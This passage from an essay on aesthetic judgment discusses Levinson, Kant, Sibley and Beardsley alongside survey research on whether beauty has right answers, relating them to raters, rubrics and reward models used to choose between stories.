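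The step to the conclusion has a gap too. An experience that rewards a critic after twenty years of practice may not be available to someone who starts at fifty with an hour a week. It is also hard to show that the critic's pleasures are greater than other people's. Scott Alexander's daughter may enjoy her song about a train more than a critic enjoys the music he admires. People who have known both kinds of pleasure could compare them, but they have changed along the way. A critic who can no longer enjoy the songs of childhood has to compare a present pleasure with the memory of an old one.

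### The cost of perfect taste

Levinson came to worry that his advice might make people too alike, because ideal critics share the same preferences and his advice would bring people closer to that ideal. In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010), he called the whole set of a person's aesthetic preferences their "aesthetic personality", which he thinks partly makes them who they are. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas has called a world in which everyone loves the same things "desolate" and "desperate".

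Levinson replies that ideal critics could still differ in three ways. They would have loved different inferior works on the way to perfect taste. They could prefer different works among those they all judged equally good. And they would experience the same work differently because they would bring different memories to it.

Riggle finds all three replies inadequate. Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so neither a critic's history nor the character of an experience belongs to it. The reply that critics choose differently among equally good works is more promising, and Levinson relied on it most. But if one critic feels like looking at a Warhol today and another at a Motherwell, it isn't clear that they are different kinds of people. If the preference is deeper and concerns the works' aesthetic value, the critics should share it.

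Hume could have avoided this problem more easily because he lets true judges differ in temperament. Levinson faces it because he requires more agreement among critics than Hume did.

Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that being unique matters. If a friend has decided to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas, that is no reason to choose Brahms's instead. Riggle also distinguishes a world in which everybody truly loves the same things from one in which many people only pretend to, and sees nothing wrong with the first.

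Riggle thinks the actual loss would be love. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, the band Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi, and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. Oscar, an ideal critic, offers to help him perfect his taste and gain access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but afraid that he might stop caring about the works he loves, which are bound up with the person he wants to be. He wouldn't mind if thousands of people shared his taste.

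Oscar himself probably couldn't love works in this way. Riggle argues that nobody could love Proust, Hemingway, ball gowns, Japanese pop and death metal all at once, because love for one sort of thing makes it hard even to imagine loving some of the others. A referee offered Marty Friedman as a counterexample, since he was a guitarist in the metal band Megadeth before he became a star of Japanese pop. But Friedman seems to have lost interest in metal as his passion for Japanese pop grew, so Riggle thinks the case supports his own view. Oscar might instead put his attachments aside and admire each work impartially, as a good moral judge would. Riggle considers this the best reply, but suspects that anyone who does this loses something essential to appreciating art.

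Riggle admits that these arguments aren't conclusive, and they count against only part of Levinson's conclusion. They give Oliver a reason not to remake his whole taste, but no reason to refuse a particular novel that Oscar recommends. Riggle agrees that people should sometimes give up an attachment, for instance one that rests on a failure of perception. He also allows that ideal critics might be a good standard for settling disputes about artistic merit, even if nobody should try to live like them.

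### Advice without a verdict

So ideal critics can probably give useful advice, but Levinson doesn't show that their verdicts are binding on people who enjoy other things. A verdict on which of two poems is better is supposed to hold for everyone, while advice can vary with the person who receives it. A twenty-year-old who loves Ovid may do best to ask a critic who loves Ovid too, and a specialist in one genre may be more helpful than someone with perfect taste in everything.

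We can also check whether advice is wrong. In the example of the dead father's house, 75 of 100 experienced readers chose the plain story. Treated as advice, their choice predicts that other readers would find the plain story more rewarding if they gave it enough time and attention. We could test this with the same rereading that would test Hume's claim about florid beauty, perhaps adding a note about the two mugs. Raters who still preferred the ornate story would have given the plain one a fair chance, and the experienced readers' preference would give them little reason to read it a third time.

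A defender of the ideal-judge account can still say that the plain story is better and that these raters are missing something. But if the raters could never come to enjoy what they are missing, the story's quality gives them no more reason to read it than a stranger's love of oysters gives them to eat oysters. If the defender replies that "better" only means better for readers who can enjoy it, the ideal-judge account becomes close to the audience account, with patient and well-informed readers as the audience.

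## Kant on beauty without concepts and the claim to agreement

Immanuel Kant would not have accepted "better for readers who can enjoy it" as a fallback defense of the plain story. He thought a person could call a wine pleasant "to me", but that it would be ridiculous to call a building or a poem beautiful "to me", because anyone who calls a thing beautiful speaks for everybody. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), the last of his three Critiques, he tried to explain what could entitle a person to speak for everybody.

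The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* presents Kant as reacting against two traditions. British writers such as Hume treated a judgment of beauty as an expression of feeling, while German rationalists such as Alexander Baumgarten treated it as knowledge of a property of the object. Kant held that people judge beauty by feeling but still claim that their judgments are right.

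### The agreeable, the good and the beautiful

Kant begins by separating three ways of liking something. Canary wine, one of his examples, is agreeable. It gratifies the person who drinks it, who then wants more. Liking a spade because it is good for digging requires knowing what spades are for. The third kind of liking is pleasure in the beautiful. A wild flower can please someone who doesn't want to own it and who, unless they are a botanist, has little idea what a flower is supposed to be.

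Kant calls pleasure in beauty disinterested, meaning that it neither comes from a desire for the thing nor produces one. He imagines being asked whether a palace is beautiful. One could reply like the Iroquois chief who preferred the cookshops to everything else in Paris, or condemn rulers who waste people's labour on palaces. Both replies may be sincere, but they don't answer the question because they are about what the speaker wants or approves of.

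It is unclear whether the brain has a distinct state that matches this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) reports that Nadal and Skov argue it does not, because people appreciate art with the same brain systems they use to enjoy food and sex. This is a weak objection to Kant, who distinguished pleasures by their relation to desire, not by where they occur. Amy Belfi and colleagues' finding that appreciating art activates the default mode network may be a stronger objection. They suggest that self-reflection, rather than self-detachment, may be part of what makes the experience special.

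Kant reasons that a person who can't trace a pleasure to any private desire will think everyone else ought to share that pleasure. This inference is hasty, because a pleasure can be free of desire and still have a private cause. For example, Hume's young man may want nothing from Ovid's poems and enjoy them only because he is twenty.

For Kant, someone who calls a painting beautiful claims that others ought to agree, even if they expect most visitors to walk past it. The claim doesn't rest on how often others have agreed before. It is harder to say what kind of "ought" this is. The philosopher Nick Zangwill, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgment, points out that a grieving person may be unable to appreciate an excellent work, and we wouldn't say that they had failed in a duty. He prefers a more austere version, in which some judgments of beauty are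 correct and their opposites incorrect, so others ought to agree only in the sense that they would otherwise be mistaken.

Kant adds that a beautiful thing seems designed, though we can't name a purpose it serves. He calls this "purposiveness without a purpose". The description fits flowers and birdsong better than short stories, because a reader usually has some idea of what a story is meant to do. Kant calls beauty that depends on such an idea "adherent" and judgments of it impure, and most judgments about art are probably impure in his sense. His theory therefore covers only part of what a rater does when choosing between two stories.

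### Why no proof can compel agreement

If two people disagree about whether a tile is green, they can check it against a colour chart. Green is a concept, and the tile either falls under it or doesn't. Kant thinks beauty isn't a concept of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains that beauty behaves for many purposes like a real property of an object, such as its weight, but that for Kant nothing in the object makes it beautiful.

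For Kant, no list of features can force anybody to find a thing beautiful. He imagines disliking a poem that a friend reads to him. The friend quotes famous critics and shows that the poem obeys all their rules. Kant would stop his ears, and would sooner believe that the rules were false, or didn't apply here, than let them decide the matter. Hume thought that a critic in this position must conclude that the fault was in himself. Kant quotes Hume's remark that critics can argue more plausibly than cooks, but he thinks critics can't settle the matter by argument any more than cooks can, because somebody has to taste the dish. A rubric might still predict which stories people will like, but on Kant's view no reader would be obliged to like a story because it scored highly.

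For Kant, "This rose is beautiful" is a judgment of beauty if the speaker is looking at the rose with pleasure. "Roses are beautiful" isn't quite one, because it generalizes from many such judgments, and a person could accept it on the evidence without enjoying any rose.

### Free play and the argument from shared powers

Kant needs a kind of pleasure that doesn't depend on concepts but isn't private. He finds it in two mental powers that everyone uses to perceive anything. Imagination gathers what the senses take in and holds it together. Understanding supplies concepts, which work as rules for how imagination does this. When I see a green square, imagination has combined the colour and the edges under the concepts "green" and "square".

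The two powers can also work together without any particular concept. Some commentators illustrate this with an abstract painting. The viewer relates its patches to one another and sees that they belong together, but can't say what they form as a whole. Imagination has produced the sort of order that understanding requires, without following a rule. Kant calls this state free play and says we are aware of it as pleasure. He explains it mostly in metaphors, and commentators still argue over how an activity can be rule-governed if no rule governs it.

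His argument for the claim to agreement then runs roughly as follows:

1. When I perceive that something is green and square, I can demand that everyone agree.
2. I could not demand this unless I could also demand that everyone share the mental condition that such perception requires, in which imagination and understanding work together.
3. Free play is that same condition, without a particular concept.
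4. So when my pleasure comes from free play, I can demand that everyone share it.

If the argument works, a single reader who takes this kind of pleasure in the plain story may demand agreement from the 73 raters who preferred the ornate one, because the argument does not depend on how many people agree.

This argument faces a dilemma, however. If all perception involves free play, then everything is beautiful, and a wet cardboard box ought to give us the same pleasure as a rose. If only some perception does, then free play needs something more than the powers everybody shares, and step 4 no longer follows. For example, two people could agree about the colour and shape of every patch in the abstract painting while only one of them felt the patches belong together. Papp (2019), in *'In General'*, attributes the problem mainly to Kant's failure to make clear how judging beauty is related to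 ordinary knowledge.

Most of Kant's defenders accept that free play is special and try to repair the inference. Karl Ameriks does so by treating beauty as objective, which makes the demand for agreement easy to understand but seems to give up what was new in Kant's position. Henry Allison reads Kant as showing only that claims to agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular claim is. This defence is more faithful to Kant, but critics such as Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell reply that Kant needs to show we are entitled to demand agreement in each particular case. A developer choosing between two stories would need that entitlement too. Paul Guyer, among others, has thought that the dilemma defeats Kant's claim.

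Theodore Gracyk takes the other side of the dilemma and argues that Kant thought everything could be found beautiful. This view is less strange than it sounds, since a photographer can make a cardboard box beautiful to people who had never looked at one properly. But it implies that nobody could be wrong to call a thing beautiful, only wrong to deny it, and it is hard to see how one work could then be better than another.

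According to Kant, people who wrongly find a thing beautiful may think that their pleasure is disinterested when it really comes from charm or a private want. A rater might pick the ornate story because the hallway resembles one in a grandmother's house, and sincerely believe that the prose was the reason. Guyer's reading allows for this mistake because it divides the judgment into two acts, first the free play that produces the pleasure, and then a reflection that can wrongly attribute the pleasure to free play. Hannah Ginsborg thinks there is only one act, in which the pleasure itself includes the claim that others should agree.

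On either reading, Kant has more difficulty with a reader who feels nothing. This reader has the same mental powers as everyone else and uses them to follow the sentences. Kant can say that the reader is distracted, prejudiced or out of practice, but he gives us no way to tell a reader who is missing a story's beauty from one who has correctly found that it has none.

### The antinomy of taste

Kant thought that two familiar opinions about taste appeared to contradict each other, and he called the conflict an antinomy. He first distinguishes disputing from quarrelling. People who dispute expect to settle the matter by proof, while people who quarrel hope to reach agreement without one. The two sides of the antinomy are then:

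- A judgment of taste does not rest on concepts, because if it did, we could dispute about it and settle it by proof.
- A judgment of taste does rest on concepts, because if it didn't, we could not even quarrel about it or claim that others should agree.

Kant's solution is that "concept" means something different on each side. A judgment of taste rests on an indeterminate concept, not on a determinate one such as "green" or "sonnet", which we could use to prove something about the object. The indeterminate concept is the idea of what Kant calls the supersensible, meaning whatever lies beyond the senses and underlies both the things we perceive and ourselves as perceivers. We can know nothing about the supersensible, so we can't prove anything from it. Both opinions are then true, and people can reasonably quarrel about a poem even though no proof could settle the quarrel.

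This removes the contradiction but does little to justify the quarrelling. Nobody could use an idea without knowable content to show that the plain story is better than the ornate one, or even that one must be better than the other. The solution is also hard to reconcile with Kant's earlier statement that beauty is not a concept of the object, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he is now using "concept" in an unusual sense. The distinction between disputing and quarrelling is useful even without the metaphysics. A reader who points out the two mugs to someone who missed them isn't proving anything, but may well persuade the other reader.

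### Judging for oneself

Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither his audience nor his friends can talk him out of it. He may pretend to agree with them to win applause, but he changes his mind only years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Kant thinks the poet is right not to defer. A judgment of taste rests on the pleasure of the person who makes it, so someone who adopts another person's verdict calls a thing beautiful without feeling the pleasure that the word is supposed to express.

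Kant accepts that disagreement can make a poet doubt whether he has judged well, and that the poet can learn from older writers by seeing how they worked. But if a hundred people praise a poem, their praise gives him at most a reason to read it again.

Zangwill is less strict, allowing that people sometimes judge a work on authority or by induction from similar works, but he adds that such judgments depend indirectly on someone having felt the pleasure. Most people seem to take the stricter view. In an experiment by James Andow, described in Florian Cova's *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, most participants said it wasn't legitimate to believe that a painting was beautiful because someone else had said so, even an expert. Their reason may have been more ordinary than Kant's, though, since participants who thought that people rarely disagree or lie about art distinguished much less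 between being told that a painting is beautiful and being told, say, that it is large.

A judge who reports verdicts without feeling pleasure is therefore not making a judgment of taste in Kant's sense. This applies to a rater who ticks off criteria without caring for either story, to one who guesses what the other raters will choose, and to a reward model, unless the model feels something. The model's score is more like the statement "roses are beautiful", because it generalizes from pleasures that raters have reported. Such a generalization can be accurate and useful, but a developer who counted it as another vote would be counting the raters' pleasure twice.

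### Asking people whether taste has right answers

Kant took it as obvious that people who call something beautiful claim everyone's agreement, and he asked what entitles them to it. Most later philosophers accepted his starting point, and some used it to argue for aesthetic realism, the view that beauty exists independently of our minds. They said that if ordinary people treat judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect, the simplest explanation is that there are facts about beauty.

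In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), Cova and Pain tested whether people do treat them this way. Thirty participants in Paris read short stories about two friends from different cultures. In one, Agathe and Ulrich hear a nightingale, and she calls its singing beautiful while he says it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that one friend was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness. They answered the same question about works of art, human faces, plain facts such as who wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and matters such as whether pasta with ketchup is good.

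Participants usually said that one friend was right about the plain facts. They seldom said so about beauty, and not significantly more often than about pasta with ketchup. Thirty more participants gave similar answers about ugliness. In a third experiment, 20 people thought of a work they found beautiful and imagined someone disagreeing. Only two said that one side would be right and the other wrong. With samples this small, Cova and Pain could easily have missed a modest difference between beauty and pasta, but not the very large one we would expect if Kant were right.

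Hume might have objected that the friends never compared a great work with a poor one. He thought people stop treating all tastes as equal only when someone puts Ogilby on a level with Milton. In *Expressivist to the core*, Rabb, Han and colleagues (2020) asked 588 people whether comparisons between works were matters of fact or opinion. They varied whether one work was older or more highly regarded, whether participants saw pictures of the works, and whether the comparison matched the participant's own preferences. None of these variations made a difference, and participants thought judgments of art were about as subjective as preferences between colours.

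The phrase "a matter of opinion" is ambiguous, because people also use it for questions that have an answer, such as who will win an election. But the wording can't explain all of these results, because other researchers got similar ones when they asked about correctness.

The largest of these studies, *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful and then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said one person was correct and the other was not, while 41% said both were correct and 52% said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness. The view that only one person was correct was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. The regions differed more over the other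 two answers. In East Asia, 54% said both were correct, while in South America 68.8% said neither was.

The question was flawed because two people who say what they *find* beautiful are each describing themselves, so they may not be contradicting each other. To see how much this mattered, the researchers asked one group of Americans to imagine a disagreement over whether a distant tower was round, and another group to imagine a disagreement over a painting. For the tower, 70.2% said that one person was correct and the other was not, compared with 13% for the painting. The figure for the painting rose to 23.3% in a further study, in which the two people said outright that it was or wasn't beautiful. The original wording therefore probably led to an undercount of people who believe such disagreements have a right answer, but they were still a minority.

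### Correctness and justification

Zangwill has a different objection. He thinks the answer "neither is right" confuses whether a person's claim is true with whether the person has good reason to make it. Someone could think that the nightingale's song really is beautiful, or really isn't, and still say that neither Agathe nor Ulrich is right, because neither has given any grounds.

People do sometimes answer this way. Cova cites a study by James Beebe and colleagues that included the statement that Confucius did not eat soup on his 21st birthday. The statement is either true or false, but only about half of the participants said that if two people disagreed about it, one of them must be mistaken.

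Zangwill suggested asking instead whether one judgment was *better* than the other. He predicted that people would say yes about the beautiful but not about the agreeable. When Cova tried this with a disagreement about something beautiful, 37.9% of participants said one judgment was better, far more than in earlier studies. But 44.7% said the same about something agreeable, and 71.4% about whether a thing was made of steel. Cova concludes that people called a judgment better simply because they agreed with it. This seems right, since each participant was imagining a challenge to their own opinion.

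Cova then separated the possible reasons for saying that neither party was right, and got these results:

| Disagreement | One is right, the other wrong | Neither is right, because they can't know | Both are right, because it depends on the person or situation | Neither is right or wrong, because there is no fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is smaller than Jupiter | 97.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday | 15.0% | 45.8% | 2.8% | 30.8% |
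| This hamburger is tasty | 1.9% | 0.9% | 61.7% | 26.2% |
| The *Mona Lisa* is beautiful | 2.8% | 2.8% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

Most of the others chose the answer that each party was partly right. Zangwill was right that people may say "neither" because they lack evidence, since nearly half did so about Caesar's soup. But hardly anyone gave that reason about the *Mona Lisa*, so a lack of evidence can't explain the earlier results.

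The row on Caesar also shows that almost a third of participants said there was no fact about whether he ate soup. Few of them can have meant this literally, so Cova should be cautious about the 40.2% who gave the same answer about the *Mona Lisa*. Some of them may have meant only that nobody could settle the question.

### What people say and what they do

Zangwill also doubts that questionnaires can reveal how people think about beauty. He compares the participants to new students of moral philosophy who insist that no moral view is more correct than any other, and then condemn anybody who disagrees. People who take part in a ritual may not be able to describe it either. On this view, we should look at what people do. They argue about films, trust some critics more than others, and feel embarrassed by some of the things they enjoy.

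Each of these habits could have another explanation. Goffin and Cova found that people who felt bad about enjoying certain works were ashamed of what their enjoyment might reveal about them, and that the feeling had little to do with whether the works were any good. In an experiment by Murray that Cova describes, most participants were willing to say that they disagreed with someone about whether a thing was beautiful without saying that the other person was incorrect. And people who argue over a painting may only be pointing things out in the hope that the other person will come to see it as they do, which is close to what Kant called quarrelling.

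The way people talk about good and bad taste fits Zangwill's view better. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz found that most people distinguish good taste from bad and think that taste can improve. Some of these people, however, defined good taste as their own or the majority's. They also thought it made sense to speak of good taste in food and wine, although Kant and Zangwill both deny that anyone's liking for these could be mistaken. So either people believe there are right answers about wine too, or they can talk about good taste without being committed to right answers about anything.

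Contesi, Terrone and colleagues argue in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* (2024) that the surveys don't resolve the traditional puzzle. As they understand it, the puzzle is that people *say* taste is subjective but *act* as if it weren't. The surveys confirm what people say but don't test how they act. Contesi and colleagues compare such people to an employer who sincerely rejects racism but passes over applicants with names that sound black. Nobody would call that employer free of racism because of their answers to a questionnaire.

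Pietroiusti, in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, replies that this misreads the philosophers. They write that people behave as if beauty were objective, without saying that the belief is hidden, and people might behave that way because they consciously believe it. Zangwill writes that when we judge confidently, we think of the opposite judgment as incorrect. That sounds like a description of conscious thought, and it is what most participants denied. Pietroiusti seems right about Zangwill, but this only settles what philosophers had assumed. People could still have an implicit belief in right answers. In the employer's case, researchers can test for an implicit belief by sending out identical applications under different names and counting the replies, but nobody in this debate has an equally clear test for beliefs about beauty.

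### From what people think to whether they are right

The surveys weaken the common-sense argument for realism because they cast doubt on what realism was supposed to explain. Cova and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys don't show realism is false. Most people could be wrong about the nature of beauty, as they could be about that of colour or time. The results also don't support one rival of realism over another. People in East Asia tended to say that both parties were correct and people in South America that neither was, and a philosopher would need a reason to trust one region's opinion over the other's.

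In the 19-country study, people with more education were less likely to say that one party to a disagreement must be wrong, and so were people who did better on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. But in a separate survey of philosophers, about 26% of specialists in aesthetics called aesthetic value subjective, compared with about 46% of other philosophers. The specialists may understand the matter better, or people who already believe in aesthetic facts may be more likely to take up the subject.

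The surveys are less of a problem for Kant than for the realists, because his main argument concerns what a person who feels a certain pleasure is *entitled* to claim, and people can have an entitlement that they never use. He could add that many people say "beautiful" when they mean "agreeable", as when they speak of a beautiful day. But if most people who call their favourite thing beautiful don't claim anyone else's agreement, then judgments of taste in Kant's sense are much rarer than he supposed. A developer who treats 73 votes for the ornate story as 73 opinions about what everybody ought to prefer is probably assuming that the raters make a claim most of them would reject.

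## Properties of the work and whether they can be stated as criteria

On the property account, a story is good because of what is in it, whether or not anyone claims that others should agree. The 73 raters who chose the ornate story could therefore all be wrong, and so could a panel of critics. A developer who scores stories with a rubric also assumes that somebody can write down the features that make a story good. Kant rejected that assumption when he denied that rules could settle whether a poem is beautiful. But a story could be good because of its features even if nobody could list them.

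Philosophers usually place aesthetic properties between plain descriptions of a work and verdicts on it. The plain story about the dead father's house mentions two mugs and has short sentences, which anyone can check. It may also be restrained and unified, which takes some sensitivity to notice. Sedivy, in *Aesthetic Properties*, finds broad agreement that people perceive most such properties directly and that they bear on a work's value. A rubric made only of plain descriptions therefore relies on two inferences, from short sentences to restraint and from restraint to goodness, and either could be wrong.

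### Supervenience

Aesthetic properties depend on a work's other features, so two works can't differ aesthetically unless they also differ in some other way. Philosophers call this supervenience. If a reader called one printed copy of a story moving and another lifeless, we'd ask what was different about the second copy, and "nothing" wouldn't be an acceptable answer.

An aesthetic difference between two works need not come from their words or paint. Sedivy describes a gallery imagined by the philosopher Arthur Danto, in which different artists have made identical red canvases. One is called *The Israelites Crossing the Red Sea* and another *Kierkegaard's Mood*, and Danto thought their aesthetic properties would differ. The example suggests that a rubric restricted to the work itself could leave out something relevant. It doesn't refute supervenience, because the canvases differ in title,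 maker and date.

Supervenience requires only that there be a function from complete descriptions of works to their aesthetic properties, so that works with the same description have the same aesthetic properties. The function may be too complex to state briefly, and similar descriptions may give very different results. If an editor changes one word of a story, supervenience doesn't imply that the story is still as moving as before.

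### Sibley's case against conditions

The philosopher Frank Sibley thought that no set of non-aesthetic features could guarantee an aesthetic one. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". There is no fixed list of what makes a person intelligent, but playing chess well counts towards it and never against it, and we can't deny that someone with enough such abilities is intelligent. A vase, however, may be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, all typical of delicate things, and still turn out to be insipid. Similarly, a bad painting in the manner of Degas can resemble a good one in line and colour more than either resembles a good Fragonard.

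Sibley allows some rules. A picture made of a few pale blue and grey bars can't be garish, and a thinner wine glass may always be more delicate than a thicker one. But he thinks having more words wouldn't solve the general problem, because even if we had a name for every shade, the colour that makes one picture delicate would still spoil another.

He also imagines a man with no taste who works out rules by watching what other people call delicate. The man is often right, but a slight change in an object could make his rules give the wrong answer without his noticing. Developers who train a model against a rubric have reason to worry about this case, because training tests many small changes and reinforces whatever scores well, so it is likely to find the places where the rules fail.

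Sibley's main evidence is that however fully someone describes an unseen object, we can still wonder whether it is graceful. This doesn't quite prove his conclusion, because people can also wonder whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, even though a rule settles it. Sibley makes a good case that people don't use conditions when they call things graceful, but a complicated rule that nobody uses might still predict what they will say. Whether such a rule exists is partly an empirical question.

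### Beardsley's three criteria

Suppose that a draft of the plain story contains this passage:

> She wrapped two mugs. She wrapped two bowls. She wrapped two good knives. Then she rang the man about the van. The van was late. The road was wet. The sky was grey.

The writer twice uses three short sentences of the same shape. The repetition helps in the kitchen passage, because the reader half notices the word "two" and understands it on the last page. It weakens the passage about the van and the weather, because it gives a wet road as much emphasis as the mugs and starts to sound like a nursery rhyme. A program could find both passages, but the pattern alone wouldn't show which one to cut. Sibley has a similar example, in which regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

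The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, accepted that devices such as repetition can help or harm a work. But he thought that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour, and that a device helps when it adds to one of them. The kitchen sentences add unity by preparing the ending, and intensity by making the number two vivid. The weather sentences are harder for him because they reduce intensity but also add a kind of unity, since the passage now ends in the rhythm it began with. Beardsley can reply that more unity improves a work only if the work doesn't lose too much of the other two properties. Harris (2025), in *Shades of value*, similarly suggests that elegance may always count in a thing's favour without making the thing good overall.

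This reply makes Beardsley's view hard to refute, because an editor can seldom change one of the three properties without changing the others. It also doesn't settle whether the ornate story or the plain one is better, because Beardsley doesn't say how to weigh intensity against unity.

*Aesthetic properties as value-justifying* traces the value of these three properties to the needs of human minds. Unity makes patterns easier to grasp, complexity makes understanding more rewarding because it is harder to achieve, and intensity brings clarity. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the value of unity depend on what people find rewarding, which a strict believer in the property account wants to avoid.

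Sibley and Beardsley disagree less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) explains that Sibley later accepted some general criteria. It makes sense to call a work good because it is comical, but not just because it contains many puns. His earlier argument was about inferring that a work is comical from its puns, whereas Beardsley's criteria are mostly about inferring that a work is good from its unity. A rubric can therefore include "the story is unified", but whoever applies it still needs taste to judge whether a story is unified.

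Other philosophers have defended more modest rules. Stephen Davies restricts each rule to one type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns, and John Bender treats rules as tendencies with exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that critics could learn such a rule only by observing works they had already judged good without it, so the rule can be no more reliable than those judgments. This is a strong objection to critics' use of rules, but it matters less to a developer who can ask good critics about a thousand stories and may need scores for a million, because rules learned from the critics' judgments could be used to score the rest.

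### Real properties that nobody can state

Even if Sibley is right, quality could still be real and more than a matter of opinion. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee. The aroma depends on the coffee's chemistry, and people recognize it reliably, but no description would convey it to someone who had never smelled it. A story's quality could likewise be a real property of the text that people detect but can't put into criteria, so a developer whose rubrics keep failing has not shown that there is nothing to measure.

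A preference isn't correct just because people share it and can't explain it. When readers share a preference for certain stories, we can measure how much of it written criteria predict, and then ask what the rest has to do with quality.

### Measuring the articulability gap

The largest attempt at such a measurement is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgments of them, in seven domains: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Each of their 42 tasks was to predict from a text how people had received it. For fiction, the outcomes included upvotes on Reddit, followers, magazine selections, awards and book deals. These outcomes came from decisions that readers, editors and juries had already made, rather than from asking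 people to compare stories. Only 16 million of the 317 million judgments are individually recorded, and the rest are totals of votes and engagement.

For each task, they compared three ways of making the prediction:

- Programs check features that a computer can calculate. One of them scores a story's plot by its paragraphing and by whether verbs become denser as it goes on.
- Written criteria are added to the programs, and a language model scores each story on them. For upvoted stories, the best included "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
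- A full model trains on the texts and outcomes themselves, with the criterion scores as extra input. It can learn patterns that nobody has put into words.

The programs come closest to Sibley's plain features. Many of the written criteria are more like Beardsley's, because a judge needs something like taste to tell whether the tension keeps people reading. The articulability gap is the part of the shared preference that the full model can predict but the programs and written criteria together can't.

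A score in these tests is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred story above the less preferred one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Reddit upvotes, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model about 0.79. The criteria's gain over guessing (0.165) was therefore about 57% of the full model's (0.29). Of the seven domains, fiction and academic peer review had the largest gaps between the criteria and the full model. For jokes on Reddit, the criteria achieved about 85% of the full model's gain, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words.

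An obvious doubt is whether someone could have found better criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to look for them. One shows a language model some successful and unsuccessful texts, asks what distinguishes them, and then tries again with the cases it got wrong. To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every fish in the net already has a tag, the pond probably holds few untagged ones. In the same way, if a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria from earlier rounds, few remain to be found. Let G be the improvement from the last round, and μ the share of its proposals that were new. The estimated limit on what remains is then

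G × μ/(1 − μ)

The limit is the total that further rounds would add if each one added a fraction μ of the previous round's gain, where μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. If the last round improved the score by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, the limit is 0.001. This assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria early, so one rare and very important criterion could make the limit too low. The researchers checked it by stopping their searches at 30 earlier points, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time. For upvoted stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

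The full model might also have scored well by using irrelevant features, such as a post's length or the time of day it was posted. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features and corrected for up to 70 of them, which lowered the full model's score on upvoted stories from 0.79 towards 0.73. If we use 0.73 in the earlier calculation and leave the criteria's score unchanged, the criteria capture about 72% of the shared preference instead of 57%. So the size of the gap depends a good deal on which features count as irrelevant, but a gap remains.

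Combining the criteria in more complicated ways, so that one could matter more in the presence of another, didn't help. Building separate sets of criteria for different kinds of story didn't help either, though it should have if horror readers and romance readers simply wanted different things.

Two people then read texts that had scored high with the full model but low on the criteria. They noticed clear writing, twists and novelty. A developer could easily add any of these to a rubric, for example as "the story has a surprising twist". The hard part seems to be saying what makes a particular twist work, which is roughly what Sibley would have predicted.

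### Shared preference is not quality

For best-of lists chosen by editors and judges, Spangher and colleagues found no articulability gap. Across domains, expert selections were the easiest to capture in criteria and community votes the hardest, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. The researchers link this pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and keeps changing without stating them.

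If experts judge fiction better than a crowd does, then the better judgments are the ones that criteria capture, which is a problem for the view that real quality lies in the unstated part. But expert selections are also generally harder to predict, so there was less for any model to capture, and they may reflect house styles that are easy to describe. So the result doesn't show that good fiction follows rules.

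The labels are upvotes, prizes and book deals, so the study measures what people preferred, not whether they were right. The full model's only inputs were the text and the criterion scores, so its advantage presumably comes from something in the text. That could be subtlety or a familiar charm that appeals to Reddit users. An upvote can also depend on how many votes a story already had, as in the experiment with unknown bands.

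Spangher and colleagues also point out that no expert wrote a rubric for the study. They took criteria from language models and from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had posted online, and a language model did the scoring. An experienced fiction editor might write better criteria, but those would have to beat the estimated ceiling to change the result. The researchers claim only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, not that the gap is the kind of tacit knowledge a person has.

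### What selection by criteria loses

If a developer selects stories by written criteria, the part of the preference that the criteria don't state could disappear from the results. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on human writing. When the criteria and the full model chose different stories from the same group, the full model's choice was the readers' favourite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's choice was.

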